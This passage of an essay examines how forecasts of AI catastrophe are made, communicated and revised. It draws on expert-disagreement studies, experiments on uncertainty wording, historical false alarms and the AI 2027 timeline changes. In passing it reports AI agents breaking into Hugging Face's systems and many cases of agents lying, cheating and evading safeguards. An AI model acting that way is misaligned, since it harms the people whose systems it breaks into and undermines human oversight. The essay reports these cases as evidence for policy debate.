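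Beyond that question, the two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The sceptics would pay most attention to new lethal technologies and to AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. The worried group was more interested in whether researchers learned to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. AI's near-term economic effects and improvements in many of its abilities would change few minds in either group.

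Both sides also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest that important new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but it also means that members of a group may shift their views together.

The two groups disagreed much less when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being because of AI. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance and the sceptics 30 percent. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

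The groups are far too small, and the organisers chose them for their disagreement, so their estimates of 20 and 0.12 percent do not represent the views of experts and superforecasters in general. But the exercise gave officials information that a consensus statement would have hidden. People who differ greatly about the probability of a disaster may still agree on what to do about it. One sceptic, for example, thought that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

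The Hugging Face incident is the sort of real event the sceptics said they wanted to see, although breaking into another company's systems is not the same as escaping shutdown. It would be worth asking the same 22 people what they think now.

### Whether agreement can come in time

In *Science and speculation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks that scientific consensus deserves its authority, but that the world may not be able to wait for a consensus on AI. Cotra compares science to a court. Courts exclude rumours even when they are probably true, because admitting them would give the state more freedom to punish people it dislikes. Scientists have similarly strict rules about evidence, which let people with very different starting beliefs agree on what has been established.

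These rules make science slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet. His argument was speculative but right. By Cotra's account, something like a scientific consensus took about 80 years to form, and the first IPCC assessment came 94 years after Arrhenius's estimate.

Cotra disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but she is more sympathetic than most people who share her worries to their argument that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. She expects that if governments relaxed their scientific standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write good rules for AI.

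AI changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When it tried to test newer tools, the experiment failed because some programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on to avoid doing them without AI. The UN panel faces the same problem even though it reports annually. It plans its next report for May 2027, ten months after the first. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, that length will grow about sevenfold between the two reports.

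Cotra still thinks scientists could agree soon enough to justify serious technical standards, though she doesn't say how likely this is. Rapid progress in AI gives researchers more to study. They already have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards, while climate scientists had to wait decades for comparable evidence.

This hope is reasonable for behaviour that people can observe and test, but less so for the chance of extinction, because the participants in the adversarial collaboration expected even the best evidence available by 2030 to settle very little of their disagreement. But Cotra is aiming for less than agreement on that number. Experts who put the risk at 20 percent and experts who put it at 0.12 percent could agree, from the same record, that an agent had evaded its safeguards, and governments could require better containment on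 that basis.

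## How numbers, wording and dates affect belief

Experts who agree on a forecast still have to choose whether to express it as a number, a range or a phrase such as "very unlikely", and whether to name a year. Researchers can measure the effect of each choice by showing the same forecast to different people in different forms.

People can respond to a forecast by believing it, worrying about it or supporting a policy to deal with it, but one response need not lead to another. A smoker may believe that cigarettes will probably kill them, feel little worry, and vote against a tobacco tax. Most experiments measure only one or two of these responses.

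### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Scientists and journalists often leave out margins of error because they fear losing people's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in all.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperatures. The unemployment text gave a figure of 1,484,000. One group saw only that figure, another also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the three topics, average trust in the number on a seven-point scale was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51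 with the verbal statement. The drop with the range was small enough to be due to chance, but the drop with the verbal statement was not.

Across four online experiments, verbal hedges lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, and ranges lowered it by 0.15. Trust in the people who produced the number fell by 0.21 standard deviations with a hedge and hardly at all with a range. One likely reason is that readers given a hedge had to imagine how wrong the figure might be, while readers given a range could see that it was within about 5 percent.

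Small changes in format also affected trust. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "±99,000" significantly lowered their trust in the figure, but adding the same range as "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not. Calling the figure "estimated" left trust unchanged, apparently because readers did not take the word as a sign of uncertainty.

The fourth experiment used migration figures, which are more controversial. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real news story. Those who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 trusted the figure as much as those who saw it without a range.

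These results should reassure publishers of official statistics, but they concern present-day facts that statisticians measure by established methods. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no such methods and disagree widely, so readers might react quite differently to a range that reflects the forecasters' uncertainty.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons report 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events, such as the results of sports matches. Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who began with "I am not sure but". They did not mark down advisers who confidently gave a range or a percentage, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, most participants preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty.

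Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports, however, that people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably". According to INSEAD Knowledge, they also preferred probabilities such as 73 or 85 percent to ones near 50, which told them less about who would win. Forecasters who put an event's chance near 50 percent may therefore seem less useful than they are.

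Ratings don't show whether people will act on the advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, tested whether they do in 12 further studies with 17,615 people, who could earn money for accuracy. In some of the studies, people predicted the total points in American football games and then saw a statistical model's prediction, such as 45 points. Half of them also learned that the model gave a 75 percent chance of a total between 30 and 60. They then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's.

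Including the interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the model's prediction. The effect went in this direction in 11 of the 12 studies, including one in which 3,622 people forecast American deaths from Covid-19. The effect is small, but it contradicts the common belief that admitting uncertainty makes a forecaster less persuasive.

However, intervals made advice more appealing regardless of its quality. In one study, Gaertig and Simmons gave some participants deliberately inaccurate predictions, and intervals increased the appeal of these too. An interval can therefore make people trust a forecast more without giving them better reason to. Readers still need a track record or a published method to know whether the interval is reliable.

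### What readers make of "very likely"

Being able to look up the IPCC's definitions of its probability words helps readers surprisingly little. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, on Climate Change, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each one, the volunteers gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors might have meant, along with a best guess. Some had no definitions, and others could open the IPCC's table at any time. The table below gives the share whose whole range fell within the official one:

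| Phrase | Official meaning | No definitions | Definitions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 5% | 8% |

This test is strict because a reader fails if either end of the range is slightly off. But many people's best guesses also fell outside the official range, especially for the more extreme phrases.

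A later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, people thought the phrases meant probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Printing the numbers beside the words in each sentence helped, but most readers still misunderstood. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that the share of people who understood the phrases as intended rose from 27 to 40 percent.

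Readers who make this mistake will underestimate the chance of a "very likely" heatwave and overestimate the chance of a "very unlikely" collapse of ocean currents. The error can be especially large for tail risks, which are very unlikely and very harmful events. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 20 percent when the authors mean 2 percent will overestimate the risk tenfold.

Budescu recommends always printing a numerical range beside the phrase and letting authors narrow it when the evidence is good enough. He also wants to redefine the phrases to match ordinary usage, which would widen the most extreme categories. Wider categories might suit climate projections, but they would make the words even less useful for catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", already includes both the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI and a chance of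 one in a million, so a panel has to give numbers if it wants officials to know the difference.

### When the date moves closer

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about a danger from AI when it is closer. In March 2024 they divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many jobs, from software engineering to nursing, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group saw no date.

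Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and rated how worried they were about losing work. They also said whether they supported policies such as a universal basic income, retraining and limits on automation. Nearer dates generally did not make people more worried or more supportive of these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that saw a date, those people were slightly more worried about unemployment than the group that saw none, but no more supportive of the policies.

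Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that people who read the 2060 forecast worried more about losing work in the next ten years than those who read the 2026 forecast. Menon and Zhang suspect that the distant date was easier to believe, but they did not test how credible people found each forecast. With three dates and several questions, one odd result could also be due to chance.

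Another possibility is that an early date was not new information. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the typical American adult already expected human-level AI soon, although the survey did not define the term.

Many people may not have a settled forecast. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024. Only 28 percent thought AI would ever do every kind of job as well as people, but 34 percent expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, so some respondents expected the second without the first. That combination isn't strictly contradictory, but few people who had thought the subject through would hold it.

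Public expectations about jobs may have changed since the experiment. In May 2026, 68 percent of 1,000 Americans surveyed agreed that AI would cause widespread job losses within ten years (Verasight, *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses*, 2026). *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. People who dismissed a near date in 2024 might take it more seriously now.

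### Extinction and present harms

Some critics say that warnings of extinction distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read none.

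The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was weaker on a ten-point scale. The headlines did not consistently make present harms seem less serious. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce this. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

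This is good evidence that hearing about one danger does not make people disbelieve in another. It is weaker evidence against the critics' main complaint, that the dangers compete for news coverage, money and legislators' time. A parliamentary committee whose members consider both dangers serious may still have time to examine only one.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

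Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand stronger AI policy, and they conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to imagine dangers they have never experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the message test did not examine them. It measured only relative appeal, so the extinction messages could have come last and still persuaded many people. It did not record whether anyone signed a petition or wrote to a representative. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

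*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a possible counterexample because it greatly affected public opinion. The researchers reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. If the researchers are right, people can take a forecast of catastrophe seriously once they have seen something like it.

Campaigners who follow this advice may win rules on chatbots for children, but that would not make forecasts of extinction more credible.

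### One evening at Harvard

People who hear at length the argument that AI could cause human extinction may react differently from people who read a headline. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes to an audience of about 180. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event.

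In both surveys, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median moved from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, which makes the change look larger than it was. Of the respondents, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

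Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. This may help explain why participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament, many of whom already knew the arguments, hardly changed their minds during four months of debate.

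The audience was unusual. Its members had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and their median estimate was about 50 percent before the talk, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. The study had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more worry afterward. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less convinced than those who answered both. The surveys show that a long argument can raise newcomers' estimates for at least an hour, but the change may not have lasted.

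### Belief without priority

Together, the experiments on AI provide much more evidence about belief than about support for policies:

| Study | Fieldwork | Belief | Worry | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | March 2024 | Little change in when people expected automation | Slightly higher after reading any date | No change |
| Hoes and Gilardi | February–June 2024 | AI seemed more capable of catastrophe | Inferred from ratings of the risks | Not among the main results |
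| Trippenbach and colleagues | October 2025 | Not measured | Not measured | Ranked messages by appeal, with extinction last |
| Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | Higher estimates of the risk | Not measured | More agreement that it is a priority, but no specific policy |

Voters can believe a forecast of catastrophe without making it a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of those who thought extinction was likely, more than nine in ten (a quarter of all respondents) did not name AI.

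Some of these voters may still care about the risk. Someone frightened of AI may put rent and medical bills first when allowed only two choices, or may think no government can stop it. Others may have said "likely" without much thought. Persuading more people that extinction is likely probably won't lead most of them to demand action.

All four experiments and the poll took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 and AI solved a Millennium Prize problem that September. Participants were therefore responding to warnings about abilities that AI had not yet shown so publicly. Events may move people more than forecasts do. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides connected to chatbots.

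## False alarms, revised dates and averted disasters

Most warnings of catastrophe are not followed by a catastrophe. The audience then has to decide whether the forecaster was wrong, was unlucky, or persuaded people to prevent it. Forecasters can also revise their dates before the original ones arrive. How an audience interprets these events affects whether it believes the next forecast.

### Why good warnings are usually wrong

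Suppose a storm may flood a seaside town. Evacuating costs $2 million and would prevent $40 million of losses if the flood came. Evacuating is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 5 percent, because the expected loss it prevents is then more than $2 million.

Now suppose the town faces 100 storms, each with a 10 percent chance of flooding it. Evacuating every time costs $200 million and prevents about $400 million of losses, but about 90 of the evacuations turn out to be unnecessary. A mayor who waited for a 50 percent chance to avoid false alarms would never evacuate, and the town would be about $200 million worse off. If a flood would do $2 billion of damage, the town should evacuate at any probability above 0.1 percent, even though nearly all its warnings might be false.

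This leaves out the chance that a false alarm makes residents less willing to leave next time. Suppose that effect eventually costs $200,000 per false alarm. Evacuating is then worthwhile if, in millions of dollars, 40p is more than 2 + 0.2(1 − p), which raises the threshold only to about 5.5 percent. If the cost were $2 million, the threshold would be about 9.5 percent. A town therefore needs to know how much false alarms reduce later responses, which researchers have studied most closely for tornadoes.

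### What tornado warnings show

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004 people spent 234 million hours under warnings each year, at a cost of $2.7 billion.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States with different false alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and controlling for other differences between the tornadoes. Where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12 and 29 percent more people. False alarms led to about as many deaths as longer notice prevented. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not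 reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to cut false alarms.

Other studies of tornadoes, hurricanes and floods have found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which draws on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, found that neither a county's actual share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice more warnings and more false alarms.

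Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of real warnings. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, but they did not think false alarms were more common. The Weather Service doesn't announce that a warning was false, and people disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Memories of earlier mistakes therefore don't easily explain why people ignored warnings, and something else about those counties may have affected their behaviour.

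The casualty figures measure the most important outcome, but they cannot show what individual people did or why. The surveys cover behaviour, but only as people report it themselves. Together they suggest that false alarms may lead to some deaths, but they do not suggest that people stop responding after a few false alarms.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning. This reduces false alarms, but forecasters miss more tornadoes and people have less time to take shelter. Simmons sees merit in the change. The meteorologist James Spann has no doubt that false alarms killed people in 2011 around Birmingham, Alabama, where the newspaper puts the share of false warnings at almost 80 percent.

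Tornado warnings may be a poor guide to how false alarms affect the credibility of catastrophe forecasts. A false tornado warning usually takes up less than an hour of a family's time, and the next warning may come within weeks. A national warning of a deadly pandemic may come once in a generation, so one false alarm can dominate a forecaster's reputation.

### A vaccine for a pandemic that never came

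In early 1976, a swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. The virus seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed more than half a million Americans. In March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

The virus did not spread beyond the base. Officials stopped the vaccination campaign in December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. By then, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. It seems to have caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people, roughly 400 in all. Insurers had refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress had made the federal government the defendant in any lawsuit. About 4,000 people filed claims, and the government eventually paid around $90 million. The new administration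 removed David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, who had proposed the campaign.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg examined the decision for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They found that the experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2 to 20 percent, but that nobody had asked for them. Even a 2 percent chance could have justified making the vaccine. If a pandemic like 1918's would have killed 500,000 people, a 2 percent chance meant 10,000 expected deaths.

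The first outbreak did not justify vaccinating everyone before the virus appeared elsewhere. Officials could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for a second outbreak, though they feared flu would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. They treated manufacture and vaccination as a single decision, which left them no easy way to respond when the virus did not spread. Russell Alexander, one of the scientific advisers, had asked what evidence should make them move from stockpiling to vaccinating, but the group never settled on an answer.

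### Reassurance before L'Aquila

Italian officials made the opposite mistake in 2009. Small earthquakes had shaken the town of L'Aquila for months, and a laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting a large one from measurements of radon gas. His method had no scientific support, and an earthquake he reportedly expected in nearby Sulmona did not occur. The authorities called a meeting of the national Major Risks Commission in L'Aquila on 31 March to calm people.

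Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. He agreed with the reporter that people should relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Some relatives testified that the reassurance had led family members to stay inside, when they would once have spent the night outdoors after a tremor.

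The statement about energy was wrong. An earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy for each unit of magnitude, so it would take about 2,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4.1, the size of the largest one that week, to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3. Swarms of small earthquakes make a large one more likely. An international commission that reviewed earthquake forecasting for the Italian government after the disaster found that swarms can raise the short-term chance of a large earthquake a hundredfold or more, but the chance usually stays below 1 percent.

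An honest statement would have been that a large earthquake was still unlikely but much more likely than usual. A 1 percent chance would not have justified emptying the town for weeks, but it might have justified a night in the car for someone in an old stone house, since that is only a minor inconvenience.

In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad protested that the court had punished people for failing to predict an earthquake, but the prosecution's case was that they had assessed the risk carelessly and misled the public. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

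The original verdict gave scientists a strong reason to either say nothing or warn of everything. The final verdict was fairer because it distinguished an uncertain scientific judgment from a false reassurance. If officials learn from Sencer to avoid false alarms and from De Bernardinis to avoid reassurance, the safest course for their careers is to state a probability and say what would change it.

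### The computers that kept working

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Experts warned that on 1 January 2000 these programs would treat the year as 1900, and that banks, power stations and hospitals might fail. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars, by common estimates, finding and repairing the faults. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

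This is known as the preparedness paradox: if people act on a warning and avert the disaster, the outcome looks the same as if there had never been any danger. Forecasters can also exploit the paradox by claiming that their warning saved everyone. Several kinds of evidence can help to tell an averted disaster from an imaginary one:

| Evidence | If the danger was real | If it was imaginary | What happened in the year 2000 problem |
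|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on unrepaired systems | They fail | They keep working | Many failed when engineers set their clocks forward |
| Faults that engineers missed | Some do serious harm | They do almost none | Mostly minor trouble, with a few serious cases |
| Places that prepared little | They suffer much more | They do about as well | They did about as well |

In 1997, managers at a Chrysler car plant in Michigan set the clocks forward to test for the year 2000 computer bug, and the security system prevented anyone from leaving. Engineers missed a fault in a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

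The best evidence for the Y2K sceptics is that countries such as Italy, which started late and spent much less, had few serious problems. The comparison is imperfect because these countries often used the same software as everyone else and received repairs that others had paid for, and some relied less on computers. But most small businesses that did nothing until something broke also managed well.

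The faults were real and some repairs were essential, but a good part of the spending was probably unnecessary. Judging the warning simply right or wrong would miss this. Anyone who expects to avert a disaster should keep records of failed tests and leave some systems unrepaired for comparison where failure would do no harm. Such a comparison is much harder for a danger like losing control of AI, because nobody could safely leave one country unprotected to see what happened.

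### How the AI 2027 dates moved

The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. They forecast several milestones, which news reports often confused. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The automated coder milestone is less demanding, and is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

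Most of the medians below come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The AGI dates for April 2026 are the January dates moved forward by 18 months, the approximate change reported in the update.

| Date of forecast | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland |
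|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

In 2025, Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and Lifland was also responding to corrections to the model. In early 2026, AI's time horizon grew faster than either had expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and began to also use AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers as evidence.

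The largest change came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and Lifland and colleagues gave AGI, as they define it, a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR put the recent growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean that progress had hardly sped up, to 2.9.

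### A delay that was partly a mistake

In early 2026, newspapers including *The Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The AI Futures Project complained that several of these articles compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one.

The year a forecaster considers most likely for an event can be several years earlier than the year by which they give it a 50 percent chance. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance reaches 50 percent only at the end of 2029. A newspaper that mistook the first date for an old forecast and the second for a new one would report a delay of more than two years, even if the forecaster had changed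 nothing.

The project shares the blame because it named its scenario after the most likely year and, as it admits, did not report its old medians prominently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at the launch that the forecasters only "sort of" expected events to move so fast. But the scenario's own page, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), had no note about the later medians until November 2025. By then, far more people had seen the title than would ever read the note. The newspapers were still right that the forecasters had changed their minds, since the actual medians became later by two to four years during 2025.

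### Learning or evasion

Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something, and sometimes merely because time has passed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 13 percent chance that AGI will arrive in any given year. The chance that it arrives within five years is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50 percent, so until it arrives, the median date is always about five years away. This belief is consistent and can be tested, though it resembles the old trick of always predicting that something is five years off. If the belief is right, there is only a 25 percent chance of ten years without AGI, and a 6 percent chance of 20. A forecaster who discards old forecasts hides the evidence that builds up against the belief as years pass without AGI.

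Large swings can also be a sign that a forecaster overreacts to news. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin have shown how much a rational forecaster's probability should move on average. If the forecaster starts at 30 percent, the sum of the squared changes until the answer is known should average 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Someone who goes from 30 to 60 percent, back to 30, up to 60 and back to 30 has already accumulated 4 × 0.3², or 0.36. One such case could be bad luck, but the same pattern over many questions would show overreaction.

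The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's assessment, but now thinks forecasters overreacted to it. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that evidence of faster AI research does little to show whether AI will soon master everything else, because that may require data that is slow to collect. Anthropic may also have sped up partly by giving researchers more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli also finds it suspicious that people update much more readily towards early dates than late ones.

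That last charge does not fit the AI Futures Project well, since the group pushed its dates back considerably in 2025. The first objection is stronger. It applies much more to the forecast of AGI before 2028 than to that of a superhuman AI researcher, which is another reason to keep the milestones separate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the changes but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Mowshowitz also thinks many people were catching up on evidence they should have accepted months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their rapid internal progress. If so, the sudden revisions reflected earlier stubbornness more than important news.

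A forecast cannot be refuted if its maker can explain away any outcome. The project's current dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. This condition is reasonable, because the forecasters want governments and companies to slow it down. But if AGI has not arrived by 2030, they could attribute the delay to any new regulation. They should therefore say in advance how large a slowdown would make the forecast no longer apply.

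### Making revisions checkable

The project already publishes dated copies of its forecasts, so readers can check what each forecaster believed in April 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo also put every numerical prediction from the scenario and its result in a public spreadsheet. This is useful because the score depended on how they combined the results. Their headline figure for progress in 2025 was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, but the average of the individual predictions was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent.

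They also explain which assumptions separate them. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, Lifland calculated how some of his own inputs would change Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder. Slightly slower growth in time horizons would move the date from June to October 2028. Requiring a longer time horizon before AI counts as an automated coder would then move it to December 2029. More of the difference therefore came from a judgment about what AI would need to do than from the trend that METR measures. Kokotajlo had recently reduced that requirement from three years of human work to one because he was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. That may have been wise, but outsiders cannot check his impression of the model.

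Forecasters can make their revisions easier to judge by naming signposts, which are observable events that would change their minds. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that if progress that year had been very fast, AI might already have been able to complete eight-hour tasks half the time. AI had not reached that level. The length of task it could complete half the time was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, a smaller speed-up than some arguments had suggested.

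A good signpost specifies the measurement and the deadline before the result is known. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines when AI can independently complete several-week software projects or automates more than half of AI research. The first signpost needs a stated success rate, and the second depends on figures only AI companies have.

Company leaders' forecasts need the same treatment. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had defined its terms more precisely and added predictions for the years leading up to 2027. Redwood therefore wrote its own version that events could prove true or false. The date is now only months away, and whether people can agree on the result will depend on the wording.

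The project's milestones are also hard to observe, because no company will fire all its engineers to test whether AI can replace them. Surveys can partly solve this problem. In one that Tadepalli cites, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Repeating the question every few months, always with GPT-5.2 as the comparison, would show whether the company was approaching the milestone.

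### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. The revised forecast, known as Moore's law, held for decades, partly because the industry adopted it as a target. Moore said that such a forecast becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry built its technology plans around Moore's law, so that firms, investors and governments could coordinate their spending. Companies that fell behind the predicted pace expected to lose business.

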